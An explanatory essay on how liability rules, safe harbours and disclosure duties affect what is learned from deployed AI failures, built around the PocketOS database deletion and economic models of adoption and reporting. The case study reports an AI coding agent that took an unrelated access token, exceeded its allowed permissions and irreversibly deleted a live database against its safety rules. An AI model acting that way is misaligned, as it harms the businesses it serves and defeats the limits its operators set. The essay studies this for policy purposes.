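# How liability rules affect what is learned from deployed AI

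## How a failure in use becomes safety data, and where liability enters

Liability rules determine who pays when a product or activity causes harm. For artificial intelligence (AI), they also affect how much people learn from systems already in use. Tests before release catch the failures that testers thought to look for. Real use produces others, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) traces to attacks, unplanned uses and behaviour that emerges only after release. Someone must notice, record and report such a failure before the developer (the company that builds the AI model or system), the deployer (the company or person that puts it to use), other companies and regulators can learn from it. But a company that takes those steps may be creating evidence for a lawsuit against itself.

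### One deletion, step by step

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on software, accounts or equipment. This one was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud provider Railway hosted the data. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, rental companies lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some could not find the records of people who had come to collect a car. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes a similar deletion in March at DataTalks.Club, a course provider, whose founder also made it public.

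Four companies were involved in the deployment, and each knew a different part of it. Anthropic knew the model, and Cursor knew how its tool passed instructions to the model. PocketOS knew which safety rules it had given the agent. Railway knew that its programming interface carried out deletions at once, although its dashboard gave users 48 hours to cancel them. Anything a company writes down at this stage can later serve as a standard for judging its conduct. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, explains that test results and incident plans let an insurer's claims staff compare what a policyholder did with what it had promised.

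The failure began in a staging environment, a copy of the software for trying out changes, where the agent ran into a problem with a login credential. It found an access token (a string of characters that works as a key) in an unrelated file and used it to delete the Railway storage volume that held the live database. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own write-up, Abdelwahab explains that the token gave access to the customer's whole account and that the interface treated the command like one from an ordinary script. At that moment the facts existed only in machine logs, some at Railway and the rest on the agent's side.

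The failure at PocketOS was easy to detect because the software stopped working for paying customers. Other failures are harder to spot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, notes that people harmed by an AI system may struggle to prove, or even recognise, that it played a part. The tracing probability is the chance that others will link a harm to the responsible company without that company's own report. It was close to one at PocketOS, but it may be close to zero for a job applicant wrongly rejected by a screening system, who may be able to bring a claim only if the company reports the error.

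To explain a loss, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent used, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). Useful logs include the user's instructions and the model's written reasoning. Developers and deployers hold most of this material, and public databases usually lack it. Companies have legitimate reasons to be wary of keeping or sharing it, since it can contain users' private data and trade secrets. They also know that a claimant's lawyer may later obtain the same logs.

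The PocketOS failure became public because the company's founder, Jer Crane, chose to describe it on X. Crane wrote that the company had contacted lawyers and was documenting everything. Posting was a risk, since it also told PocketOS's customers how their records had vanished. Railway, the host, published its account once it had recovered the data. By then, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). Outsiders therefore had accounts from the customer and the host, but none from the companies that built the agent. Those companies' silence does not prove that they feared a lawsuit or that they learned nothing internally.

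Even those two accounts differed about the backups. Crane reported that the deletion had destroyed them too. Abdelwahab writes that it made them look unavailable, and that Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Only Railway could confirm which account was right. Blame was just as hard to place. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Crane held Railway more responsible than Cursor. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors (training and design), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information around the agent) and cognitive errors (faulty steps in its understanding or action). The over-powerful token was a contextual factor, and the wrong guess about what the volume contained was a cognitive error. If something in the model's training or in Cursor's code made such guesses likely,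 that would be a system factor, but outsiders cannot check this.

Legal risk can also affect how a company handles its own investigation. Trout and colleagues cite evidence from cyber insurance that companies bury forensic findings to avoid creating proof of negligence. They expect the same with AI, but this is an argument by analogy. Several of them work for insurers, who would gain from fuller disclosure, but they also criticize insurers, some of whom helped clients keep damaging findings quiet.

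Sharing findings with other companies also risks leaks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on 23 academic and industry experts, warns that reports on agent security can expose confidential information and that attackers may target the reporting process.

Railway quickly changed its programming interface to hold every deletion for 48 hours, and Abdelwahab calls the episode one of the "data points" for deciding what to make safer next. A company that makes such a repair also shows claimants that a safer design was available. The change protects only Railway's customers. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*).

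### Who pays

Suppose one of the rental companies sues over its lost bookings. Under **negligence**, the injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The rental company would have to show, for instance, that a careful host asks for confirmation before it deletes a database, or that a careful deployer does not leave a key with full permissions in a file. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that US courts generally treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness. If all four companies had taken reasonable care, the rental company would bear its own loss.

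Under **strict liability**, the injurer pays for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. The rental company would still have to prove who caused the loss, but not that they were careless. US law applies this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and parts of product liability law come close to it. But van der Merwe and colleagues noted in 2024 that courts had most often held that software is not a "product" unless it forms part of a physical one. A company can also sometimes limit its duty of care by contract, which matters here because PocketOS was a customer of both Cursor and Railway.

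Under **insurer-first compensation**, an insurer pays the victim at once and may then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The insurer's later claim is called **recourse**, or subrogation in the insurance trade. Ordinary liability insurance instead protects the policyholder against other people's claims, so a victim may have to wait until someone has established that the policyholder is responsible.

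| Rule | Who pays for the lost bookings | What the claimant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Any of the four companies that was careless, or nobody | Loss, cause and lack of reasonable care |
| Strict liability | The company that caused the loss, careful or not | Loss and cause |
| Insurer-first compensation | The insurer, at once | A loss that the cover includes |
| Recourse | The responsible company, which repays the insurer | Whatever the underlying liability rule requires |

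Negligence and strict liability still apply under insurer-first compensation, but the insurer takes over the dispute about cause and care from the victim. The insurer may have more money and experience to pursue it, or may decide that the sum is too small to justify the effort.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is legal protection for those who meet a stated condition, such as reporting promptly or following a standard. The two main forms are **immunity**, which removes a penalty or the duty to pay damages, and **evidence protection**, which keeps a report from being used in court or enforcement but leaves the underlying liability in place.

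If Railway had sent its account of the deletion to a regulator within a week, a law that gave prompt reporters immunity from damages would have prevented the rental companies from collecting anything from Railway. Under a law that gave evidence protection instead, they could still have sued, but they would have had to build their case from other material, such as PocketOS's own logs. That restriction would have hurt these victims only modestly, because the tracing probability was high. Where it is low, the protected report may be the only evidence, and evidence protection then harms victims nearly as much as immunity would.

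NTIA raised the possibility of safe harbours for disclosing incidents and for sharing safety information between companies. It also noted that some commenters doubted whether AI companies should have such protection for harms their systems cause. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), which concerns India, suggests liability protection for good-faith reports and anonymity for whoever files them. Anonymity addresses the worry that customers will read a report and go elsewhere, which protection from lawsuits does not.

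### Incidents, near misses and exposure data

An incident is an event in which a deployed system caused harm or broke a stated limit. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The PocketOS deletion was an incident on both grounds, because it caused harm and the agent ignored its safety rules. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), from the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), classes the event as an incident based only on harm, because the harm was real and not just potential. If no rule had forbidden the deletion and Railway's 48-hour delay had already covered its programming interface, someone would have undone the deletion and the event would have been a near miss. Railway could have learned the same lesson with almost no harm done, but no angry customer would have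 had a reason to publish it.

Legal definitions of incidents often leave out near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that a "serious incident" under the European Union's AI Act requires actual harm. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, is somewhat broader and includes cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses with AI, and Trout and colleagues doubt that developers would voluntarily report any that could hurt their reputation.

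Counting failures is also difficult. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the PocketOS deletion as one incident with three reports, so counting reports would triple it. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, merged such duplicates and were left with 487 public records of agent failures and vulnerabilities. Of these, 92 had no attacker, and 87 of those involved real harm. These numbers depend heavily on who publishes. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 24% involved real harm, but excluding the ten most prolific sources raises the share to 40%. Neither percentage is the chance that an agent will do harm, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident.

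Turning a count of incidents into a rate requires exposure data, which measure the amount of use, such as miles, flights or agent tasks. Trout and colleagues wanted an AI counterpart to road deaths per mile driven but concluded that they could not calculate one from public data. They instead compared the growth rates of two indices, one built from signs of trouble, such as lawsuits and banned accounts, and the other from signs of use, such as active users and company spending.

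### Two questions about any rule

A liability rule can change both how much AI companies deploy and how much of what happens in deployment becomes known. These effects should be considered separately because they can run in opposite directions. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a year, one task in 10,000 ends in an incident, and one incident in five becomes known.

Suppose a legislature grants immunity to every company that passes a certification test and does not require them to report incidents. Deployment grows by half. Victims stop suing, so courts no longer force companies to hand over documents, and the share of incidents that become known falls to one in ten. Suppose instead that the legislature leaves liability alone and punishes companies that fail to report. Deployment shrinks by a fifth because each task now carries a compliance cost, while the known share doubles. To keep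 the arithmetic simple, both cases assume that the agents stay as safe as before, although in practice a rule may also change how much care companies take.

| | Tasks | Incidents | Known incidents | Known incidents per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Immunity for certified companies | 1,500,000 | 150 | 15 | 10 |
| Penalties for not reporting | 800,000 | 80 | 32 | 40 |

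Incidents rose by half under immunity and fell by a fifth under the reporting penalties, but a regulator who saw only the known incidents would conclude that immunity had made agents safer and the penalties had made them more dangerous. Exposure data alone would not correct this mistake. Known incidents per task, in the last column, still differ fourfold between two groups of equally safe agents, because the share of incidents that became known differed by a factor of four.

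## How liability changes the pace of deployment

In the example at the end of the last section, immunity raised the number of agent tasks by half and reporting penalties cut it by a fifth. Neither change is good or bad in itself. Deploying a technology is one way to find out whether it is harmful, and economists disagree about how much early deployment society should want in order to learn this. They disagree mainly about whether people could learn the same thing without early deployment.

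### Learning by adoption

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, asks how quickly a planner who cares about everyone's welfare should let AI spread. In each of the model's two periods, the planner picks a level of adoption between 0 (none) and 1 (everywhere). Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b*. If the AI is harmful, each unit also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*, so a planner who knew of the harm would not adopt at all. The planner initially assigns a probability *μ* to the AI being harmful. Gains and losses in the second period are discounted slightly, by a factor *δ*.

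In this model, regulators learn whether the harm is real from use of the AI. If the AI is harmful, the chance that evidence of this appears during the first period equals the level of adoption, from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption. When an adoption level of *x* produces no evidence, the planner's probability of harm falls from *μ* to *μ*(1 − *x*) / [*μ*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *μ*]. A lack of evidence is therefore reassuring after wide use, but it leaves the probability unchanged if nobody has used the AI.

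If the planner can withdraw the AI after one period, full adoption has an expected payoff of *b* − *μd* in the first period and *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* in the second, since the planner keeps using the AI only if it has proved harmless. With a benefit of 1, damage of 3, a discount factor of 0.9 and a 45% chance of harm, the planner expects to lose 0.35 in the first period and gain 0.495 in the second, so adoption is worthwhile. A planner who could learn nothing would expect a loss in both periods and would not adopt the AI.

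If adoption is irreversible, whatever the planner adopts in the first period stays in place in the second, even if it proves harmful. Discovering the harm then protects only the part of the economy that has not yet adopted. The planner may still want some early use to learn from, but not so much that no part of the economy is left to protect.

Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which evidence of harm turns up with a fixed probability however little anyone uses the technology. Early adoption then has no value as a source of information, and if it is irreversible, there is a reason to wait for the lab. The table below applies Gans's payoffs to the same invented benefit, damage and discount factor, with a 50% chance that the lab detects a real harm. Leaving learning aside, the planner breaks even when the chance of harm is one in three, so a planner who puts it at 30% is an optimist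 and one who puts it at 35% is a pessimist. (Two of the solutions printed in the January 2024 manuscript contain slips in the algebra, so these figures come directly from the payoffs.)

| How the planner learns | Reversible? | Best first-period adoption at a 30% chance of harm | Best first-period adoption at a 35% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| From adoption | Yes | 100% | 100% |
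| From adoption | No | 59% | 46% |
| In the lab | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the lab | No | 0% | 0% |

Learning from adoption makes the pessimist bolder whether or not adoption is reversible, but it makes the optimist more cautious only when adoption is permanent. Reversibility strengthens the case for early adoption because a trial that goes wrong then causes one period of damage instead of two.

Gans thinks lab results carry over poorly to cases where AI interacts with human behaviour. For instance, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in the short run but change how people behave once it is widely used.

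The model also assumes that full adoption always reveals a harm if there is one. If it did so only 80% of the time, the planner who puts the chance of harm at 45% would expect an overall loss of 0.017 instead of a gain of 0.145, and should not adopt, because an unnoticed harm would continue through the second period. The argument for early deployment is therefore weaker for failures that are unlikely to be traced, such as wrongly rejected job applications, than for deleted databases.

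### The case for going slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that adoption should be gradual. In their model, each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". If it does, damage proportional to the technology's capabilities begins at a random date in the sectors that use it, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

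As years pass without a disaster, the planner grows more confident that none is coming. A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the current rate at which a disaster might arrive, multiplied by the chance that the sector gets stuck with the new technology and by the cost of getting stuck. The cost of getting stuck is the old technology's lost output plus the damage, minus what the new technology still produces. Since the risk falls over time and the extra output grows, every sector eventually switches. If sectors differ only in the damage they would suffer, those that would suffer the least switch first.

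Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up later. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the planner initially assigns a 20% probability that a disaster is coming and, if it is, expects to wait 20 years for it. Half of the sectors using the technology when disaster strikes cannot switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the planner lowers the probability that one is coming to about 8%.

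Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if the new technology grows by 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption because a disaster would do more damage, and a few years' delay matters little compared with a very large future gain. These durations are not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the underlying numbers are.

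The two models differ mainly in where evidence comes from. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it arrives with time, whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before use becomes widespread. They also accept that people might learn more from early adoption, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. On irreversibility, Gans works out the two extremes, while each sector in Acemoglu and Lensman's example has an even chance of getting stuck with the technology. Damage grows with capability in Acemoglu and Lensman's model but stays fixed in Gans's.

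The better assumption for AI agents varies by case. Tests of the model alone could easily have missed the combination of faults behind the PocketOS deletion, and Railway could fix its part quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to withdraw even after it became clear that they hurt learning.

In both models, evidence arrives without anyone deciding to look for it. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) points out this gap. In the paper's model, a company that moves resources into investigating harm lowers its chance of producing a successful product.

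### The value of lessons to others

A company weighs only its own costs and benefits, rather than everyone's as a planner would. The companies in Acemoglu and Lensman's model bear only part of the damage and therefore adopt too early. They may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform.

Strict liability corrects this by charging the company for the harm it causes. However, nobody pays the company for what others learn. Once Jer Crane had described the PocketOS deletion, other hosts could check whether their own interfaces deleted data immediately, and other deployers could search their files for keys that granted too much access, all without owing PocketOS anything for the warning. Economists call this a positive externality, a benefit to outsiders that its producer cannot charge for.

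In this example with invented numbers, a company is considering a deployment that would earn it 3 and cause an expected harm of 4 to other people. The lessons from it are worth 2 to other companies and regulators in one version of the example, and 0.5 in the other.

| | Lessons worth 2 | Lessons worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Private benefit | 3 | 3 |
| Expected harm | −4 | −4 |
| Value to society, including lessons | 1 | −0.5 |
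| Company's result under strict liability | −1, so it does not deploy | −1, so it does not deploy |
| Company's result with no liability | 3, so it deploys | 3, so it deploys |

Strict liability stops the deployment whether the lessons are worth 2 or 0.5. This is a mistake if they are worth 2, because the deployment is then worth 1 to society, but it is correct if they are worth only 0.5. With no liability, the company deploys in both cases. Negligence has the same result as no liability if the harm of 4 remains even after the company takes reasonable care.

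For simplicity, this example assumes that the company captures the whole benefit to its customers through its prices, and that the private benefit includes anything the company learns for itself. The lessons must also reach people who can use them. If only half of the lessons' value reaches those people, it falls from 2 to 1 and the deployment only breaks even for society. A legislature that loosens liability to promote learning, but then lets reporting stop, loses the benefit it wanted.

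### Paying for the lessons

One remedy is to keep strict liability and pay the company what its lessons are worth to others. The company's gain or loss would then match society's: a gain of 1 when the lessons were worth 2, and a loss of 0.5 when they were worth 0.5. It would therefore deploy only when society benefited. But nobody knows the value of the lessons in advance, and a flat subsidy of 1.5 would make both deployments profitable for the company, including the one that leaves society worse off.

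A government could reduce this problem by paying companies for usable data about failures rather than for deployment, since paying them to deploy would give them no more reason to report failures. Under strict liability, a company also pays for the harm it causes, so it would profit from an extra incident only if the payment for reporting it exceeded the damages.

Reducing the company's liability by the value of the lessons has the same effect on the decision to deploy as a subsidy of the same amount. If the lessons are worth 2 and the expected harm is 4, the company would earn 3, pay 2 for the harm and keep 1. But victims would bear the other half of the harm, and the company would have less reason to be careful. A subsidy spreads the cost over taxpayers and leaves the victims' claims intact.

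Acemoglu and Lensman propose a tax on use, equal in each sector to the expected damage that the company does not bear. If lessons also count, the right charge is that damage minus the value of the lessons the company isn't paid for, so it can be a tax or a subsidy. With no liability, expected damage of 4 and lessons worth 2, the charge is a tax of 4 − 2 = 2. Under strict liability the company already pays for the damage, so the charge is 0 − 2 = −2, a subsidy.

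Where regulators cannot tailor a tax to each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with low potential damage may use the technology freely and the others must wait until a set date. If Gans is right that evidence comes from use, the early sectors would also provide some of that evidence, although failures in low-risk uses may be a poor guide to failures in high-risk ones.

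### Harms too large for the company to pay

Strict liability deters a company only to the extent that the company can pay. Suppose the expected harm of 4 comes from a 1% chance of losing 400, and the company's assets are worth 10. Victims could collect at most 10, so the company's expected liability is 0.1 rather than 4. It would deploy even if the lessons were worth only 0.5. Learning from adoption is also least attractive for such harms, because the first clear evidence may be the disaster itself.

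*Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) studies this problem for semi-autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles. Both the AI and its human user can cause ordinary accidents that hurt third parties. The AI may also pose a risk of harm so extreme that full liability is impractical.

In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua conclude that making a company pay more than the actual harm for its AI's ordinary accidents can benefit society, even if companies then do less research. For example, a company might owe $130,000 for an accident that did $100,000 of damage. The surcharge discourages companies from giving the AI too much autonomy, which partly makes up for the liability they escape on extreme harms.

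If a company's research reduces the AI's risks in general, which Chen and Hua call "balanced" research, a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of both autonomy and research. But if the research targets only the extreme risk, no liability rule achieves full efficiency, likely because a surcharge on ordinary accidents doesn't reward the company for preventing extreme ones. Regulation that limits the extreme risk directly can then do better. Presenting the same work at a seminar, Hua (2024) added that the best level of liability differs between the AI and the human user even when they cause identical losses.

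A surcharge leads to vehicles with less autonomy, which produce less experience of how autonomous driving fails. A limit on extreme risk may have the same effect.

### When suppliers withdrew from medical implants

Medical implants provide evidence of what companies do when their liability risk suddenly rises. In the 1980s, the American company Vitek was the leading maker of jaw implants, which contained a plastic from the chemical company DuPont. The implants began to break up inside patients, and the many lawsuits that followed bankrupted Vitek in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied only about five cents' worth of material per implant but had the money to pay. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

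DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and other large suppliers left the market. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as their main reason.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) measures how these events affected innovation. The 2019 draft covers 46,645 US medical device patents, with application dates from 1985 to 1995, in 2,696 technical categories. Galasso and Luo compared categories in which at least 80% of patents concerned implants with all other medical device categories. They excluded jaw and breast implants, where the failures and lawsuits had been concentrated, so that the results would reflect the loss of suppliers more than patients' fear of those products.

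The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other over the same years. After 1990, implant categories produced 0.56 fewer patents a year than if they had kept pace with other devices, a 36% fall from the expected 1.54. Gans gives 35% from the published version. The two groups had moved together before 1990, and the gap grew to almost 0.9 patents a year by 1995.

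| Comparison | Result after 1990 |
|---|---|
| Implants against other medical devices | 0.56 fewer patents per category a year (36%) |
| The same, without firms that patented in both groups | 0.46 fewer |
| US firms against foreign firms | A further fall of 0.34 for US firms |
| Applications to sell high-risk implants, against other high-risk devices | About 50% fewer |
| Polymers used in implants, against other chemicals | No significant fall |

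Excluding firms that patented in both groups made the estimate only slightly smaller, so firms moving their research from implants to other devices does not explain most of the fall. The fall was larger among US firms than among foreign firms, which sold in the same US market under the same product liability law but had easier access to suppliers abroad. This suggests that lost supplies contributed to the fall, not just weaker demand or the implant makers' own fear of lawsuits.

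In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers of raw materials for implants from liability as long as they took no part in designing or making the implants and their materials were not defective. Implant patenting recovered within about five years. Galasso and Luo treat this as only suggestive evidence that the exemption caused the recovery, because implant makers had also been looking for new suppliers and offering them better protection against claims.

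The study uses patents and applications to measure innovation, which leaves out what doctors and companies learned from implants in use. Galasso and Luo estimate that losing the implants cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but this does not fully account for the benefit of fewer failures, so it does not establish a net loss to society. The shock also differed from a move to strict liability. DuPont won in court, so its problem was the cost and uncertainty of defending itself. A strict but predictable rule might have driven away fewer suppliers.

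Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. They describe a large supplier of a general-purpose input, many small customers that could go bankrupt, and harms that are hard to predict. Anthropic is in a similar position when it supplies a model to Cursor and, through Cursor, to a small company such as PocketOS. A developer that feared lawsuits from one small market might refuse to serve it. The small companies in that market would then stop deploying, and others would lose whatever they might have learned from those deployments. The developer's research might show no decline, just as polymer patenting did not fall when the implant makers lost their supplies.

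### When liability increases research

Moderate liability seems to encourage research. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) studied manufacturing firms and found that higher expected liability costs went with more product innovation when those costs were low to moderate, but with less when they were very high. At the sample average, liability costs raised research intensity (research spending relative to a firm's sales) by 15%. One explanation is that a company that pays for accidents has a reason to design products that cause fewer of them.

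The comparison was between large US firms in the 1980s, and those that did more research may also have made riskier products. Galasso and Luo report more support from their earlier work, which found that patenting of medical devices fell in US states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Doctors who face less liability have less reason to want equipment that prevents injuries, so manufacturers have less reason to invent it.

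These findings are compatible with the collapse in implants. DuPont spent more than $40 million defending a product line that had earned it a few thousand dollars, a burden far beyond the moderate range. An AI developer that could predict its damages and insure against them might keep deploying and spend more on safety. A developer that faced open-ended claims from a minor line of business would have good reason to leave that business.

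Lawsuits can also slow deployment without slowing research. Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), found that medical device companies introduced fewer new products in categories that attracted lawsuits but did not slow their patenting.

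## How liability changes what companies look for and report

Outsiders may not learn of a failure because the company did not look for it, did not record it or did not report it, and each of these calls for a different remedy. A fine for hiding a known failure does not apply to a company that never found it, and it gives a company that did find it a reason not to keep evidence.

### Whether to study a risk

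In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model how firms decide whether to study their products' risks and disclose what they find. Each firm makes a different product that may harm its buyers. At first, everyone knows how likely each level of harm is, but nobody knows the actual level for any product. The firm decides whether to pay for a study that reveals it. If it does, it publishes the result or, where the law allows, withholds it. Finally, the firm sets a price, and buyers weigh that price and any harm they expect to bear against the product's value to them.

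Suppose first that there is no liability, so buyers bear the harm. In this invented example, a harmless product has 10 buyers at a price of zero, and each increase of 1 in the price or the expected harm means one fewer buyer. Production costs nothing, and the harm per unit is equally likely to be 0 or 4. If buyers expect a harm of *h*, the firm can earn at most (10 − *h*)²/4. That is 25 if they know the product is harmless, 9 if they know the harm is 4, and 16 if nobody knows and they expect the average of 2.

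When disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes a good result and suppresses a bad one. Buyers cannot tell a firm that is hiding a bad result from one that never did the study. Suppose four of every six firms do the study. Two find no harm and publish. The other two find a harm of 4 and stay silent, as do the two firms that did no study. The average harm among the four silent firms is 3, so buyers expect a harm of 3 from any silent firm, and each silent firm earns 12.25.

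| Firm's profit, before the cost of the study | Compulsory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Study finds no harm | 25 | 25 |
| Study finds a harm of 4 | 9 | 12.25 |
| Average with a study | 17 | 18.625 |
| No study | 16 | 12.25 |
| Most the firm would pay for the study | 1 | 6.375 |

Compulsory disclosure reduces the study of risks for two reasons. A firm that gets bad news can no longer hide it, and a firm that never looked no longer falls under suspicion. (The example is consistent as long as two thirds of firms can do the study for 6.375 or less.)

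Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they find no simple test for which one is. Their argument for voluntary disclosure is that more firms study their products' risks under it, some discover that their product is safer than buyers feared, and more people then benefit from that product.

If the aim is for outsiders to learn about failures, compulsory disclosure can work better, even though fewer firms learn about their own risks. Suppose that 30 out of 300 of these firms could do the study at a cost of 1 or less. Under voluntary disclosure, 200 firms do the study and about 100 discover a harm, but none of them publishes it. Under compulsory disclosure, only 30 firms do the study, but about 15 discover a harm and publish it.

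The model leaves out two things that matter for AI. Its firms choose how careful to be before they do the study, so they cannot use the result to fix the product. A real developer can fix problems it finds, which gives it a reason to look under either rule. The model also gives every firm a different product, so one firm's disclosure has no effect on the others, and the value of its lessons to them is not counted.

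Compulsory disclosure would not discourage studies if a government could order exactly the right ones. US regulators already require some studies, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, but such rules cover only the risks that a regulator has thought of. Mattress makers, for instance, must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic.

A negligence rule does not change these results. Firms in the model take reasonable care, so they never owe damages, and buyers still bear the harm.

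If strict liability makes the firm compensate every victim in full, buyers no longer care how dangerous the product is. Publishing a bad result then does not reduce sales, so the firm does equally well whether disclosure is compulsory or voluntary. The study is still useful, because the firm can set its price according to the damages it expects to pay. In the example, it charges 5 for a harmless product, 7 for a harmful one and 6 if it does not know. Its profits are again 25, 9 and 16, so it would pay at most 1 for the study.

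Strict liability therefore removes companies' reason to hide bad results, but it also removes the extra incentive to run studies that came from being able to hide unfavorable findings. Whether disclosure is mandatory still matters to outsiders, because a company that gains nothing by hiding a result also gains nothing by publishing it. If companies paid for all the harm they cause, a legislature could require disclosure without discouraging any studies.

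### When companies do not pay for all the harm

Companies avoid part of the cost of the harm they cause when some of it is never traced to them. Buyers who expect to bear some of the loss care about safety, so a bad safety result reduces sales. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2006) studies a firm in this position that already knows how safe its product is. Even if the firm publishes nothing, its price can reveal how safe the product is.

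If a firm bears little of the liability, safer products cost it more overall, so it signals safety with a high price. It then sells too few safer products, and compulsory disclosure may help. If the firm bears most of the liability, safer products can cost it less, and it typically signals safety with a low price. Compulsory disclosure would then raise the price and reduce sales, leaving society worse off.

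Even when buyers can infer a product's safety from its price, other developers cannot tell from the price which fault to fix. Price also reflects safety only if buyers care about the harm, and an employer who buys hiring software does not suffer when it wrongly rejects an applicant.

Companies that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause also have less reason to investigate risks. A company with $10 million in assets loses $10 million whether an accident causes $40 million or $400 million in damage, so it gains nothing from studying which to expect.

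Disclosure can also lead to lawsuits that nobody would otherwise have filed. A company that expects this has a reason not to disclose, even under strict liability.

### A condition for reporting

The following condition is an illustration with invented numbers. A company knows that its system has caused a harm. Let *L* be the damages it would owe, *R* the reputational and legal cost of exposure, *q* the tracing probability and *P* the penalty for hiding the harm. A report makes tracing certain, so it costs *L* + *R*. Silence costs nothing unless someone else traces the harm, in which case the company pays all three amounts. It therefore reports if

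*L* + *R* ≤ *q*(*L* + *R* + *P*).

Suppose damages are 10, the exposure cost is 2 and the tracing probability is 0.3. Reporting costs the company 10 + 2 = 12. If there is no penalty for staying silent, the expected cost of not reporting is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6. The penalty would have to be 28 for the two costs to be equal, because 0.3 × (12 + 28) = 12.

| Tracing probability | Cost of silence without a penalty | Penalty needed |
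|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 108 |

The penalty needed to make companies report harms rises steeply as the harms become harder to trace. A small fine would be enough for a deleted database that customers notice within minutes, but for a wrongly rejected job applicant, the fine might have to be many times the damages. Companies can be penalized for incomplete reports, as the robotaxi company Cruise was. But in the base case, a company with assets below 40 would not report harms however large the official fine.

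Higher damages make the problem worse. If *L* doubles to 20, the necessary penalty rises from 28 to about 51. Reporting can cost a company less under a negligence rule than under strict liability. A careful company that puts its chance of losing in court at one in five expects to pay damages of 2 instead of 10, so a penalty of about 9 is enough. However, the report may help a claimant prove that the company was careless.

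An exposure cost of 2 may be too low. In a separate article on product liability, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) estimate that getting one dollar to a victim takes, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses, although that figure includes other parties' costs as well as the company's. *R* can also be negative if customers reward candour. Insurance and safe harbours can change several of these terms at once.

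The condition applies only to a company that already knows about the harm. A penalty of 28 makes such a company report, at a cost of 12. If it had never looked, it would have had nothing to hide, and its expected cost would have been 3.6. So the penalty that makes a company report known harm also makes it cheaper not to look for harm, much as compulsory disclosure does in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

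The chance to repair a fault, by contrast, gives a company a reason to look for it. If each repeat of the fault has an expected cost of 3.6, looking is worthwhile when it prevents at least three repeats, ignoring the cost of the search and the repair. Companies therefore have more reason to look for faults that recur than for rare ones.

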